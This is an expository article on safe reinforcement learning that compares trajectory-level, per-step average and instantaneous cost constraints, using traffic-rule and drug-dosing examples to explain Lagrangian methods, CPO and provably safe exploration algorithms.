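# Safe Reinforcement Learning in Driving and Healthcare: Obeying Traffic Rules and Patient-Data Limits at Every Decision

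## What it means to obey a rule at every decision

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from the numerical scores that follow them. In safe reinforcement learning, the program should earn a high score while also following rules about what it may do. Most of this work limits the total harm a program does over a whole run, averaged across many runs. Traffic law and patient-data law, however, forbid individual acts, so a driver who has stopped at nine red lights must still stop at the tenth. For rules of this kind, some researchers require the limit to hold at every decision.

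### States, actions, rewards and costs

The agent is the program that makes decisions, and the environment is whatever it acts on. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general introduction to the subject, describes the loop between them. The agent keeps a state, its summary of the situation, and a rule called the policy turns that state into an action. The environment then returns a new observation, the agent updates its state, and the loop repeats. After each action, the agent also receives a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. Learning means adjusting the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. A trajectory is one whole run of states and actions.

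For a car approaching a red light, the state consists of the car's speed, its distance from the stop line, the colour of the light and the position of other vehicles. The actions are degrees of braking and acceleration. The reward increases with progress towards the destination, and the trajectory is the whole trip.

Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, built a system that recommends treatment, using the records of 47,144 past stays in intensive care. Every hour it reads a patient's vital signs, laboratory values and pain reports, and proposes doses of opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine. A trajectory is one patient's stay. They trained one policy to reduce only pain, and another to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Patients died somewhat more often in stays where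 the clinicians' actual doses were closer to the pain-only policy (a correlation of 0.119), and less often where the doses were closer to the joint policy (−0.316). These are correlations in old records, and nobody used either policy to treat a patient, but they suggest that what the reward leaves out can matter a great deal.

The reward for that second policy includes a penalty for death, weighted ten times as heavily as pain. Deducting points for each breach of a rule in the same way would not ensure that the policy obeys it. If crossing on red loses 100 points and the time saved earns 101, the best policy crosses. Zhao (2026) likewise argues in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that developers should not represent hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because optimisation can trade them off against other rewards.

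Safe reinforcement learning usually tracks a cost separately from the reward. The cost of an action in a state measures how far it breaks a rule, and the threshold is the highest cost allowed. For a self-driving car, the cost could be 1 if it crosses the stop line on red and 0 otherwise. For a treatment system, the cost could be the hourly dose of a drug, and the threshold could be the maximum hourly dose. Thresholds can also change over time. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives the example of a speed limit that changes during a drive.

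### Three ways to limit a cost

In this section, cₜ is the cost at step t of a run with n steps, E is an expected value (an average over everything that might happen under the policy), and P is a probability. Wachi and colleagues list seven kinds of constraint, three of which matter most here.

A trajectory-level constraint puts a budget B on the expected total:

E[c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ] ≤ B

A per-step average constraint puts a threshold d on the expected cost of each step taken separately:

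E[cₜ] ≤ d, for every t

An instantaneous constraint puts the threshold on the cost itself, at every step, with no averaging:

P[cₜ ≤ d] = 1, for every t

The per-step average constraint is easy to mistake for a rule about single decisions. Suppose a trip includes ten red lights, each one step, with a budget of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.05. Three policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Expected total at most 0.5 | Expected cost at most 0.05 at each light | Cost at most 0.05 at each light, with probability one | Trips with a violation |
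|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at every red light | Met | Met | Met | 0% |
| Crosses each red light with probability 0.05 | Met | Met | Broken | 40% |
| Crosses only the last one, with probability 0.5 | Met | Broken | Broken | 50% |

The policy in the middle row has an expected cost of 0.05 at every light, so it always satisfies the per-step average constraint. But the chance of completing a trip without a violation is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. The car therefore runs at least one red light in about four trips out of ten, and its low expected cost would not excuse those violations in court.

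The averaging can also run across people. Suppose the maximum dose of a drug is 10 milligrams an hour, and a policy gives 9 to nine patients in ten and 15 to the tenth. The expected dose is 9.6, which is within the limit, but one patient in ten gets 50% more than the maximum. Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study a constraint that requires the expected cost to meet the threshold in every state the agent reaches, so one patient's low dose cannot offset another's high one. This constraint averages only over the policy's random choice of action, but it still permits a policy that gives any patient a dose of 15 one time in ten and 9 otherwise. Amani and colleagues call it a "milder definition" than a limit on each action.

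An obvious fix is to set every threshold and the budget to zero. In theory, this works if costs are never negative, because an average of zero then rules out a positive cost in any run that could happen, and all three constraints become equivalent. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies a limit on expected cost as soft if it is above the lowest possible cost, since some trajectories may exceed the limit as long as others keep the average within it.

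But a threshold of zero doesn't suit many rules, because they limit an amount rather than forbid it. A maximum dose of zero, for example, bans the drug. Many of the proofs also need slack below the threshold. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, assume that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the threshold, which is impossible at zero if costs are never negative. Giving safe actions a negative cost creates slack, but it also lets safe actions offset unsafe ones again. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, show this with 100 runs in which the cost alternates between −1 and +1, and any cost above zero breaks the rule. The costs add up to a total violation of zero, although half the runs broke the rule. This total is the soft violation. The hard violation counts every negative cost as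 zero before adding, so that nothing cancels.

A paper's name for a constraint may not match its formal definition. Li and colleagues use "stepwise safety" in their introduction to mean a limit on the cost at each step, but their formal definition limits the expected cost at each step. That is the constraint that let the car run red lights in 40% of trips. A limit that applies at every step can also allow violations. Wachi and colleagues prove that a budget which must hold in every run is equivalent to a limit at every step, with the remaining budget as the threshold. A car with a budget of two red lights per trip could run both and still obey this limit, because the threshold is 2 at the start, 1 after the first violation and 0 after the second. An instantaneous constraint fits traffic law because the law fixes the threshold for each act, regardless of what the car did earlier.

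### The actions that remain

An instantaneous constraint has a simple reading as a menu. Amani and colleagues define the safe action set of a state as all the actions whose cost in that state is within the threshold:

A_safe(s) = { a : c(s, a) ≤ d }

Obeying the rule means choosing from this set every time. In the treatment example, the set contains every dose up to the maximum. As Amani and colleagues point out, the task then becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each state has its own list of available actions. The list may be unknown, because the agent has to learn the costs from noisy measurements. Their work, like much of the field, therefore guarantees that the agent stays within the set "with high probability" and not with certainty.

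An action that breaks no rule now can still make a later violation unavoidable. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, 40 metres from the stop line at a red light, breaks no rule by holding its speed for two more seconds. But it is then about 12 metres from the line and, at a firm braking rate of 7 metres per second squared, needs about 14 metres to stop, so it will cross on red unless the light changes. It has reached a dead end, a state from which every available action breaks a rule now or later. The same can happen in treatment if, for example, a hospital protocol caps the daily total of a sedative and also forbids stopping it abruptly. A system that keeps every hourly dose within the limit but uses up the daily total by evening must then either exceed the cap or stop the drug abruptly.

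*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) separates the states that satisfy the rules now from the smaller set in which the policy will keep satisfying them. In *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) let the cost depend on where an action leads, and they define an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to a next state that puts the cost over the threshold. Taken literally, this definition would often leave no safe actions on a real road, where almost any action carries a tiny chance of a skid or a brake failure. It is usable only once someone has decided which outcomes count as possible, and Shi and colleagues assume that the agent knows this list in advance.

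Wei and colleagues assume that every state contains at least one safe action, though the agent does not know which. The agent can therefore always recover at the next step, unlike the car 12 metres from the line. Their model leaves out that car's situation, which any driving system has to plan for.

### Obedience during training and after it

An agent that learns by trial and error may break the rule while it learns. Learning produces a sequence of policies, each an adjustment of the one before. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) divides the field between safety after convergence, which requires only the final policy to satisfy the constraint, and safety during training, which requires every policy in the sequence to satisfy it. That includes the first policy, which the agent follows before it has learned anything.

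How much violations during training matter depends on where the training happens. A car that runs red lights in a simulator harms nobody, so only the finished policy has to obey the rules. A car that trains on public roads breaks actual traffic rules whenever it makes the same mistake. In medicine, developers mostly avoid the problem by training offline on records of past treatment because, as Zhao notes in the healthcare review, unsafe exploration on patients is unacceptable. Offline training involves no new treatment decisions, so it cannot break a treatment limit. But it gives no assurance that the finished policy will obey those limits, because the policy may recommend rare actions, for which the records offer the least support.

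An agent needs some prior knowledge to be safe from the first step. Amani and colleagues assume it knows one safe action in every state. Li and colleagues assume it knows a whole policy that stays strictly within the limits, and suggest that for driving this could be a cautious controller following fixed rules. Wei and colleagues drop such assumptions and acknowledge that an agent that starts with no knowledge of the costs cannot avoid violations. They prove an upper bound on how fast hard violations accumulate during learning, which is a much weaker guarantee than never running a red light.

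### Where the traffic and privacy examples come from

Driving was already a standard motivation in this literature before December 2023, when Wei and colleagues used both driving and patient data to motivate a constraint at each decision. Amani and colleagues, for example, had earlier described a car that earns reward for a fast journey while respecting "traffic safety standards". Wei and colleagues write in their introduction that autonomous vehicles must obey traffic rules at all times, and that healthcare systems that respect privacy and confidentiality can recommend personalised treatment without breaking data protection regulations.

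The paper offers its driving and healthcare examples as illustrations and does not return to them. It encodes no traffic law or privacy statute. Its only experiment uses Frozen Lake, a toy environment in which the agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid to reach a goal without hitting hazards. The cost function assigns 1 to hitting a hazard and −1 to every safe move. Results on such a grid can show that an algorithm behaves as the proofs predict, but not whether anyone can write a right-of-way rule, or a patient's refusal of consent, as a function that returns a number for each state and action.

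### Limits on treatment and limits on data

In the healthcare half of the illustration, two kinds of medical rule tend to be confused. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual medical example of an instantaneous constraint, a maximum dose at each step. This limit on treatment protects the patient's body, and its cost depends on the patient's condition and the drug given. The rule Wei and colleagues mention protects the patient's information by limiting who reads, keeps or passes on which part of the record, and for what purpose.

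A system can satisfy either kind of rule while breaking the other. It might recommend an ordinary dose after reading psychiatric notes it had no permission to open, or use only authorised data and recommend an overdose.

Dose limits and data rules also apply to different parts of the mathematics. In the system that Romero-Hernández and Camara built, the only actions are drug doses, so a dose limit removes some actions from the list. A data rule can't be applied this way, because none of the actions involve handling data. The system reads the patient's record to form its state before it chooses a dose, and the developers used the 47,144 past stays before the finished policy made any recommendations. To bring a data rule under an instantaneous constraint, a designer would first have to make data handling part of what the agent decides, with actions such as opening a file or sending a field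 to another system, and a state that records what the patient has agreed to.

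## The case for limiting total cost over a trajectory

Most algorithms limit the total cost of a trajectory, partly for convenience, because a total cost has the same mathematical form as a total reward. Some harms also add up, and a designer can, in theory, make a limit on the total as strict as a limit at every step.

### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent and its environment. It specifies the states, the actions, the rewards and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so any past event that still matters has to be part of the state. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* develops the theory of a version with a cost and a budget for each rule. If R(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π, C(π) its expected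 total cost and B the budget, the task is to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ B

Most papers also discount future rewards and costs, multiplying those at step t by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1.

Kushwaha and colleagues summarise Altman's main results, including that with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, though it may have to choose actions at random. Suppose a car can take a slow route with no hard braking, worth 10 points, or a fast route with one hard brake, worth 20. If the limit is an average of 0.3 hard brakes per trip, the best policy takes the fast route on 30% of trips. For small problems with known probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy exactly. The unknowns are how often the policy takes each action in each state, and total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies.

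### Putting a price on cost

Driving and treatment have far too many states for that, and nobody knows the probabilities. The usual approach is the Lagrangian method, which replaces the budget with a price. The price is the Lagrange multiplier λ, and each round has three steps:

1. Train the policy with an ordinary algorithm, using r − λc as the reward, where r is the original reward and c the cost.
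2. Run the policy and estimate its expected total cost C.
3. Change the price to max(0, λ + β(C − B)), where β is a step size.

The price therefore rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under. Suppose that driving faster saves time but causes more hard braking, and that the best policy with an average of c hard brakes a trip earns 12c − c² points. At a price of λ, the policy that maximises 12c − c² − λc has 6 − λ/2 hard brakes. With a budget of 2 and a starting price of zero, the first five rounds look like this:

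| Round | Price, step size 1 | Hard brakes | Price, step size 3 | Hard brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 2.5 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 2.25 | 7.5 | 2.25 |

Both columns approach a penalty of 8 per hard brake, which is how much reward a car that already has 2 hard brakes would gain from one more. The Lagrangian method searches for the penalty that meets the budget, whereas a fixed penalty for breaking a rule has to be guessed in advance.

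The table also shows the method's two weaknesses. With the small step, every policy up to round 5 is over budget. With the large step, the price overshoots and the policy swings between too cautious and too reckless. In the two-route example the swinging never stops, because the car takes the fast route at any price below 10 and never takes it above 10. No single price produces the 30% mixture. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) deals with this by averaging the policies from a sequence of prices. Its guarantee applies to the average, so individual policies in the sequence may be over budget.

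### Constrained policy optimization and its successors

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted the policy to stay near its budget throughout training. Their algorithm, CPO, considers only policies close to the present one, where "close" means that the average divergence between their action probabilities is at most δ. It uses runs of the present policy to estimate the reward and cost of its neighbours, and moves to the one with the highest estimated reward within the budget. They proved that the new policy's expected cost is at most

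B + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε measures how much the new policy's choices change expected future cost in the worst state. This can be a very weak guarantee. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it permits an excess of 140, although a policy that incurred a cost of 1 at every single step would total only 100. In their simulations of walking robots, the algorithm kept to its limits much better than this bound would suggest.

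CPO was a landmark, and researchers still build on it, as in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026). But in *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Halev and Liu (2021) describe it as computationally demanding and call the Lagrangian method the most common approach to cumulative limits. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the version known as PPO-Lagrangian is appealing because it needs only small changes to the code of PPO, a popular learning algorithm.

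Many newer variants try to keep the Lagrange multiplier, the penalty weight on cost, from swinging. The best known adjusts it with a PID controller, a method borrowed from engineering. The ordinary update responds to the excess cost accumulated so far, and the PID version also responds to the present excess and to whether cost is rising or falling. In the simulated tasks of *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents act on camera images, PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier met its cost limits consistently, while costs under plain PPO-Lagrangian fluctuated around them. But the extra terms need tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports violation rates between 51% and 99.8% on one simulated task, depending on how a single PID term is set.

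Solving exactly for the best Lagrange multiplier (the weight on cost) at each round would not help either. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, the exact solution is the maximum multiplier whenever cost is over budget and zero whenever it is under. Wachi and colleagues' comparison of algorithms lists no theoretical safety guarantee for CPO, PPO-Lagrangian or the PID version.

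### Reasons to limit the total

Wachi and colleagues attribute the popularity of this formulation to how well it fits standard methods. The expected total of r − λc equals the expected total of r minus λ times the expected total of c, so any method that learns from rewards can learn from r − λc. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves that if the policy may exceed its cost limit by a small margin, learning with the constraint takes essentially no more data than learning without it.

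Researchers disagree about whether limits at every step are harder to learn than a limit on total cost. Kushwaha and colleagues call them significantly harder, while Wachi and colleagues expect them to be easier in both theory and practice. The answer probably depends on the rule. An agent can check a dose against a maximum before giving it, but it can't tell in advance whether a manoeuvre will end in a skid.

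Chance events give a stronger argument for budgets. Suppose that one patient in a thousand has a dangerous fall in blood pressure at any effective dose of a sedative. A rule that this must never happen would mean sedating nobody. A budget of two such falls per thousand patients allows careful sedation but rules out a policy that causes five. The same applies to a car whose tyre may burst on any trip. But the argument covers only outcomes that no policy can prevent, so it doesn't justify running a red light when the car could have stopped.

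Some harms also build up over many acts rather than coming from any single one. Doxorubicin, a chemotherapy drug, damages the heart muscle in proportion to the total amount a patient has received. According to emc, a compendium of British product information, the lifetime total should not exceed 450 to 550 milligrams per square metre of body surface, or 400 for patients at high risk. If each treatment cycle delivers 60, seven cycles bring the total to 420, and the eighth brings it to 480, past the lower end of the 450 to 550 range. The eighth dose is the same size as the first, so a fixed limit on each dose could not allow the first and forbid the eighth.

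The risk of heart damage from doxorubicin rises gradually with the total dose, with no point at which the drug suddenly becomes unsafe. Pfizer's *doxorubicin hydrochloride* prescribing information, revised in July 2024, puts the probability of heart muscle disease at 1 to 2% after 300 milligrams per square metre, 3 to 5% after 400, 5 to 8% after 450 and 6 to 20% after 500. The lifetime limit is a decision about how much of this risk to accept in return for treating the cancer, and a budget expresses that kind of decision well. The decision may also need revising as estimates of the risk change. *New insights into mitochondrial quality control in anthracycline-induced cardiotoxicity* (2025) cites early work that found heart failure in 7% of patients at 550 milligrams per square metre and later analyses that found it in 26%.

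Doxorubicin illustrates a limit on total cost, but the limit has to hold for each patient. A limit on the expected total would let one patient's low total offset another's high one. A patient with a limit of 450 mg/m² has 30 mg/m² left after seven cycles of 60 mg/m². The budget also has to include past treatment. The prescribing information tells doctors to count earlier doses of related drugs, so a patient who starts treatment at a new hospital may have little of the budget left.

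### What a budget implies for single violations

A limit on the expected total does restrict how often a policy breaks a rule at all. Suppose the cost is 1 at every step that breaks the rule and 0 at every other step, so that the total N is the number of violations in a run. Every run with a violation adds at least 1 to the sum of N over all runs. The share of runs with any violation therefore cannot exceed the average number of violations:

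P[N ≥ 1] ≤ E[N]

This is a form of the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. With a budget of 0.001, at least 999 trips in 1,000 are expected to be free of violations. The bound can be much higher than the true probability. A policy that runs ten red lights on one trip in 1,000, and none on the others, has an expected count of 0.01, ten times its probability of a violation. A designer who relies on the bound will therefore reject some policies that are safe enough.

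Wachi and colleagues prove the link for undiscounted costs. This condition matters because discounting gives later violations less weight. If a car makes ten decisions a second, it reaches step 500 after 50 seconds. With γ = 0.99, a violation at that step has a weight of only 0.0066, so a policy that breaks the rule there on 15% of trips has an expected discounted cost just under 0.001.

If costs are never negative, a budget of zero rules out violations at every step included in the total. This holds even with discounting, because a positive cost with a tiny weight is still positive.

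A budget of zero works even for rules that limit an amount. To enforce a maximum dose of 10 milligrams an hour, the designer sets the cost to max(0, dose − 10). Only the excess counts, so a total of zero means that no dose exceeded 10. Any instantaneous constraint can take this form, so in principle the theory of budgets already includes limits at every step. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) uses a budget of zero for hazards that an agent must never touch. The paper notes that most experiments allow a much larger budget, with 25 as the standard in the Safety Gymnasium benchmark.

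### No slack at a budget of zero

Many proofs for the Lagrangian method assume Slater's condition, which requires that some policy have an expected total cost below the budget by a positive margin ζ. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) calls the condition mild in practice, because designers usually know of such a policy. That is reasonable for a positive budget, since a very cautious driving policy will often satisfy the condition. But if costs are never negative, the condition always fails at a budget of zero.

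The proofs need slack because it limits how high the price can go. Let π* be the best policy within the budget, π₀ a policy with slack ζ, and λ* the correct price. At that price, no policy does better than π* once it is charged for going over budget and credited for staying under. In particular, R(π*) ≥ R(π₀) + λ*ζ, and so

λ* ≤ (R(π*) − R(π₀)) / ζ

In the hard-braking example, the best policy earns 20 points, and a policy with no hard braking earns 0 and has a slack of 2. Dividing the 20-point difference by the slack shows that the Lagrange multiplier is at most 10; its correct value was 8. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Dong and Wang, 2021) uses a bound of this kind to limit the range of multipliers its algorithm has to search. If the slack is zero, the formula divides by zero and gives no bound.

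A finite penalty can still work when the bound is empty. In the same example, a penalty of 12 ends hard braking altogether. But if the reward were 10√c, the best policy at penalty λ would have 25/λ² hard brakes, which is 0.25 at a penalty of 10, 0.0025 at 100, and above zero at any finite penalty. Also, with B = 0, the term C − B is never negative, so the update cannot lower a penalty that has overshot. Wagner and colleagues describe the results of Lagrangian methods in this setting as either unsafe or too cautious to complete the task.

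A small positive budget restores the slack but makes learning slow. Vaswani and colleagues prove that the data needed to find a policy that strictly meets its budget grows as 1/ζ², where ζ is the slack, and that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. Because the slack can't be larger than the budget, cutting the budget from 0.1 to 0.001 to get a better guarantee from the union bound multiplies the smallest possible value of 1/ζ² by 10,000. For learning from data collected by another policy, *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) proves that no algorithm can ensure zero violation without Slater's condition.

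Wagner and colleagues avoid the problem by not using a penalty weight. Each update in their algorithm must achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available near the current policy, and can use any remaining freedom to increase reward. They prove that an idealised version, with finitely many states and actions, converges to zero cost whenever a zero-cost policy exists, and to the best reward among such policies. A budget of zero is therefore achievable in principle, but the theorem holds only in the limit of infinitely many updates, and the algorithm they ran only approximates the idealised one. After any finite amount of training, the policy may still break the rule occasionally, and tests can easily miss this. A policy that breaks the rule on 0.3% of trips has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 test trips without a violation.

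## The case for a limit at every step that the agent learns

An agent trained towards a budget of zero still violates the limit during training, and possibly afterwards. An agent could instead check each action against the limit before taking it. That is easy if someone can write the cost down in advance, as when a car compares its speed with the speed limit. But nobody knows beforehand exactly how far a dose will lower a particular patient's blood pressure, or how quickly a car will stop on an unfamiliar wet road. In such cases, the agent has to learn the cost from measurements while the limit already applies.

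Between 2021 and 2023, four groups published algorithms for this problem, with proofs. The algorithms differ in how they treat an action whose safety is still uncertain. Those of Amani and colleagues and Shi and colleagues avoid the action until the data show that it is safe. Those of Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, and Wei and colleagues allow it until the data show that it is unsafe.

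### Acting on the worst plausible cost

SLUCB-QVI, an algorithm by Amani and colleagues, learns over K episodes of H steps each, where an episode could be a trip or a patient's stay. A list of m numbers, called features, describes each state-action pair, and the cost is their weighted sum. The agent doesn't know the weights, but it knows the features and, in every state, one safe action with a cost strictly below the threshold.

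In each episode, the agent goes through five steps:

1. It fits the weights to all past cost measurements by least squares.
2. It builds a confidence set, which contains every set of weights that fits the measurements reasonably well, given their noise.
3. For each action, it finds the highest cost that any weights in the confidence set would produce.
4. It keeps only the actions whose highest plausible cost is within the threshold.
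5. Among these, it takes the action with the highest optimistic estimate of future reward.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and an action has an estimated cost of 0.6, with an uncertainty of 0.3. The agent excludes the action because its cost could be as high as 0.9, even though the estimate is below the threshold. Once the uncertainty falls to 0.1, the highest plausible cost is 0.7 and the action becomes available. Uncertainty usually shrinks with the square root of the number of relevant measurements, so this reduction takes about nine times as much data. In the meantime, the agent can always take the known safe action.

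The agent can learn about an action without taking it because the limited quantity varies linearly with the action. Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls in proportion to the dose, and the limit is a fall of 20 mmHg. If the data show a fall of between 1.5 and 2.5 mmHg per milligram, the largest permitted dose is 8 milligrams. Results at 8 milligrams might narrow the range to between 1.8 and 2.0, which would raise the largest permitted dose to 10 milligrams.

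This gradual approach needs intermediate actions. Amani and colleagues therefore assume "star convexity", meaning the agent can also choose any blend of an action's features with those of the known safe action. If the only choices were no drug and a 10-milligram tablet, the agent might never give the tablet, even if it were safe.

The safety guarantee covers all of training at once. If the true weights lie in every confidence set, the agent never exceeds the threshold. With a failure probability of 0.01, the value used in the paper's simulations, the agent has at least a 99% chance of completing all the episodes without a violation. But in those simulations, Amani and colleagues tuned the width of the confidence set by hand instead of using the width from the proof.

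### What caution costs in reward

A cautious agent passes up good actions while it gathers data, and regret measures the reward it loses. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret bound for SLUCB-QVI is

κ · √(m³H⁴K), with κ = 2H / (d − c₀) + 1

where d is the threshold and c₀ is the cost of the known safe action, taken in the state where that cost is highest. With 100 times as many episodes, the bound is only 10 times as large, so the average loss per episode falls to a tenth. The factor κ depends on how much room the known safe action leaves. For 24 hourly decisions and a threshold of 0.8, κ is 97 if the safe action costs 0.3, and 481 if it costs 0.7.

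The original proof of this bound contains an error, which Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) identified in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*. The proof needs the agent's reward estimates to be accurate for every value function it might compute, and it counts these functions with a method from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the available actions are fixed. With a safety limit at every step, a tiny change in the estimated cost can add or remove an action, and the estimated value of a state may jump. Roknilamouki and colleagues show that star convexity prevents such jumps, and recover a similar bound with an extra factor that grows slowly as the threshold tightens. The error does not affect the safety guarantee, which depends only on the cost estimates.

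Star convexity often fails in driving. Roknilamouki and colleagues give the example of a car that can either wait at an intersection or accelerate hard to merge ahead of the oncoming traffic. Anything in between causes a collision, so the car cannot move gradually from waiting to merging. Their algorithm, NCS-LSVI, first tries small random variations on the known safe action, all of which are certain to be safe. It uses the results to estimate the weights, then considers actions further away. They prove that, with high probability, it also breaks no limit.

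That proof depends heavily on linear costs. The agent has to use slight variations in how a car waits to infer what would happen if the car accelerated hard. It can do this if the features already describe the gap in traffic and the car's acceleration accurately, but then most of the safety knowledge is in the features the designer chose.

Zhao and colleagues find the same trade-off more widely in their survey. Methods that gradually expand a safe region need less prior knowledge than those that start with a fixed one, but they explore more conservatively.

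### Staying out of unsafe states

SLUCB-QVI assumes that every state the agent can reach has a safe action. Shi and colleagues drop this assumption in their algorithm, LSVI-NEW, which also allows the cost to depend on the next state.

LSVI-NEW starts from a "safe subgraph", a known set of states and actions within which the agent can safely complete an episode. For a car, this would be a cautious way of driving together with every situation it could lead to. The algorithm then works backward from the last step of the episode. It keeps an action only if two conditions hold:

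- The highest plausible cost is within the threshold for every next state that could follow.
- Each of those next states still has at least one permitted action of its own.

In the red-light example, working backward rules out holding speed for two more seconds, because the car would then be too close to the line to stop.

The agent needs an exact list of possible next states in advance, but not their probabilities. If the list omits a possible state, the agent may enter an unsafe state. If it includes an unsafe state that could never follow, the agent may reject the best action forever.

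Uncertainty about later steps can also keep the agent from taking a good action now. Even if its estimate of the cost of turning left is exact, the agent may avoid the turn because it has too little data about the road beyond. LSVI-NEW therefore gives the agent a bonus for exploring where earlier, current or later steps are uncertain.

Shi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent meets the limit at every step of every episode. Their regret bound is m^1.5 · H³ · √K / Δ, where Δ is roughly the smallest safety margin that the known safe subgraph leaves at any step. They also prove that, in the hardest environments, any safe algorithm must lose reward at least on the order of H/Δ², so halving the margin quadruples this minimum loss.

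The regret bound also requires that small differences between safe choices do not grow at later steps. This assumption can easily fail in traffic, where a car that reaches a light one second later than another may have to wait a full minute.

### Learning without a known safe action

Xiong and colleagues start with an agent that knows nothing about safety. They assume only that some policy could complete an episode safely from the starting state. Since such an agent will sometimes break the rule, they track its hard violation over all steps of all episodes:

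violation = Σ max(0, cₜ − d)

The SUCBVI algorithm subtracts the uncertainty from each cost estimate instead of adding it. It treats every state as safe until the data show otherwise and assumes at first that no action leads to a dangerous state. Each time the agent sees an action lead to a new state, the algorithm records this and repeats a backward calculation similar to LSVI-NEW's.

When the agent is in a state that seems to have no safe way out, SUCBVI ignores cost and takes the action with the highest expected reward. A car that could no longer rule out a collision might therefore keep making progress when it should brake. The proof still holds because it bounds how often such situations arise, but a designer would want the car to reduce the harm when they do.

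LSVI-AE, the algorithm of Wei and colleagues, returns to costs based on features, though it can also learn smooth non-linear costs. In each state, the agent chooses the action that maximises

Q(s, a) − Z · max(0, ĉ(s, a) − d)

where Q is an optimistic estimate of future reward, ĉ is the lowest plausible cost and Z is a penalty weight. After each episode, Z rises by the amount of any violation, and it is always at least k in episode k. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, it never comes down.

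With a threshold of 0.8, the cautious rule of SLUCB-QVI and the aggressive rule of LSVI-AE compare as follows.

| Estimated cost | Uncertainty | Highest plausible cost | Cautious rule | Lowest plausible cost | Aggressive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Excluded | 0.3 | No penalty |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Allowed | 0.5 | No penalty |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | Excluded | 0.6 | No penalty |
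| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 | Excluded | 0.85 | Penalty of 0.05 × Z |

In the third row, the agent probably breaks the rule if it takes the action, but it receives no penalty. By the fourth row, it has learned that the action is unsafe, and the penalty soon becomes large enough to deter it. If an episode has 15 steps, each worth at most 1 point, the penalty in the fourth row is at least 0.5 in episode 10 and at least 50 in episode 1,000. The later penalty exceeds the 15 points available in a whole episode.

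Wei and colleagues argue that bold exploration early on makes most later episodes safer. They prove a regret bound of √(m³H⁴K) and, for linear costs, a violation bound of H√(mK). In their proof, actions that the agent already has reason to think unsafe contribute at most 2H² log K to the total violation, an amount that grows very slowly. The rest comes from costs that the agent has underestimated, so a harsher penalty would do little to prevent it.

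### What the violation bounds promise

If total violations grow with the square root of the number of trips and reach 100 after 10,000 trips, they will reach 1,000 after a million, even though the average per trip falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Wei and colleagues prove that in some environments the expected violation is at least of the order of √(HK). Xiong and colleagues prove that if an agent's expected regret is never more than 1/24 of the highest possible total reward, whatever the environment, then its expected violation in some environment is at least of the order of √(SKH), where S is the number of states. An agent that starts with no prior knowledge therefore cannot learn well in every environment without breaking rules. SLUCB-QVI and LSVI-NEW are exempt from this result only because they start with something known to be safe.

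These bounds limit the total excess, not the number of violations. Over 10,000 trips, a total excess of 100 could mean 100 violations of size 1 or a violation of size 0.01 on every trip. Where the law prohibits an act outright, the designer can avoid this ambiguity by counting every violation as the same size.

A fixed cost also improves the bound. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least g, Xiong and colleagues show that the total violation is at most about S/g + S²AH², where A is the number of actions. Apart from logarithmic factors, this bound does not grow with the number of trips, but it can be very large. With 1,000 states, 5 actions and 100 steps per trip, the second term alone is 50 billion. A trip can add at most 100 to the total, so the bound is no tighter than that maximum until the car has made 500 million trips.

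Low regret does not show that an agent is safe either. Regret compares the agent's reward with that of the best policy that obeys the rule, and a car that runs red lights can earn more reward than that policy.

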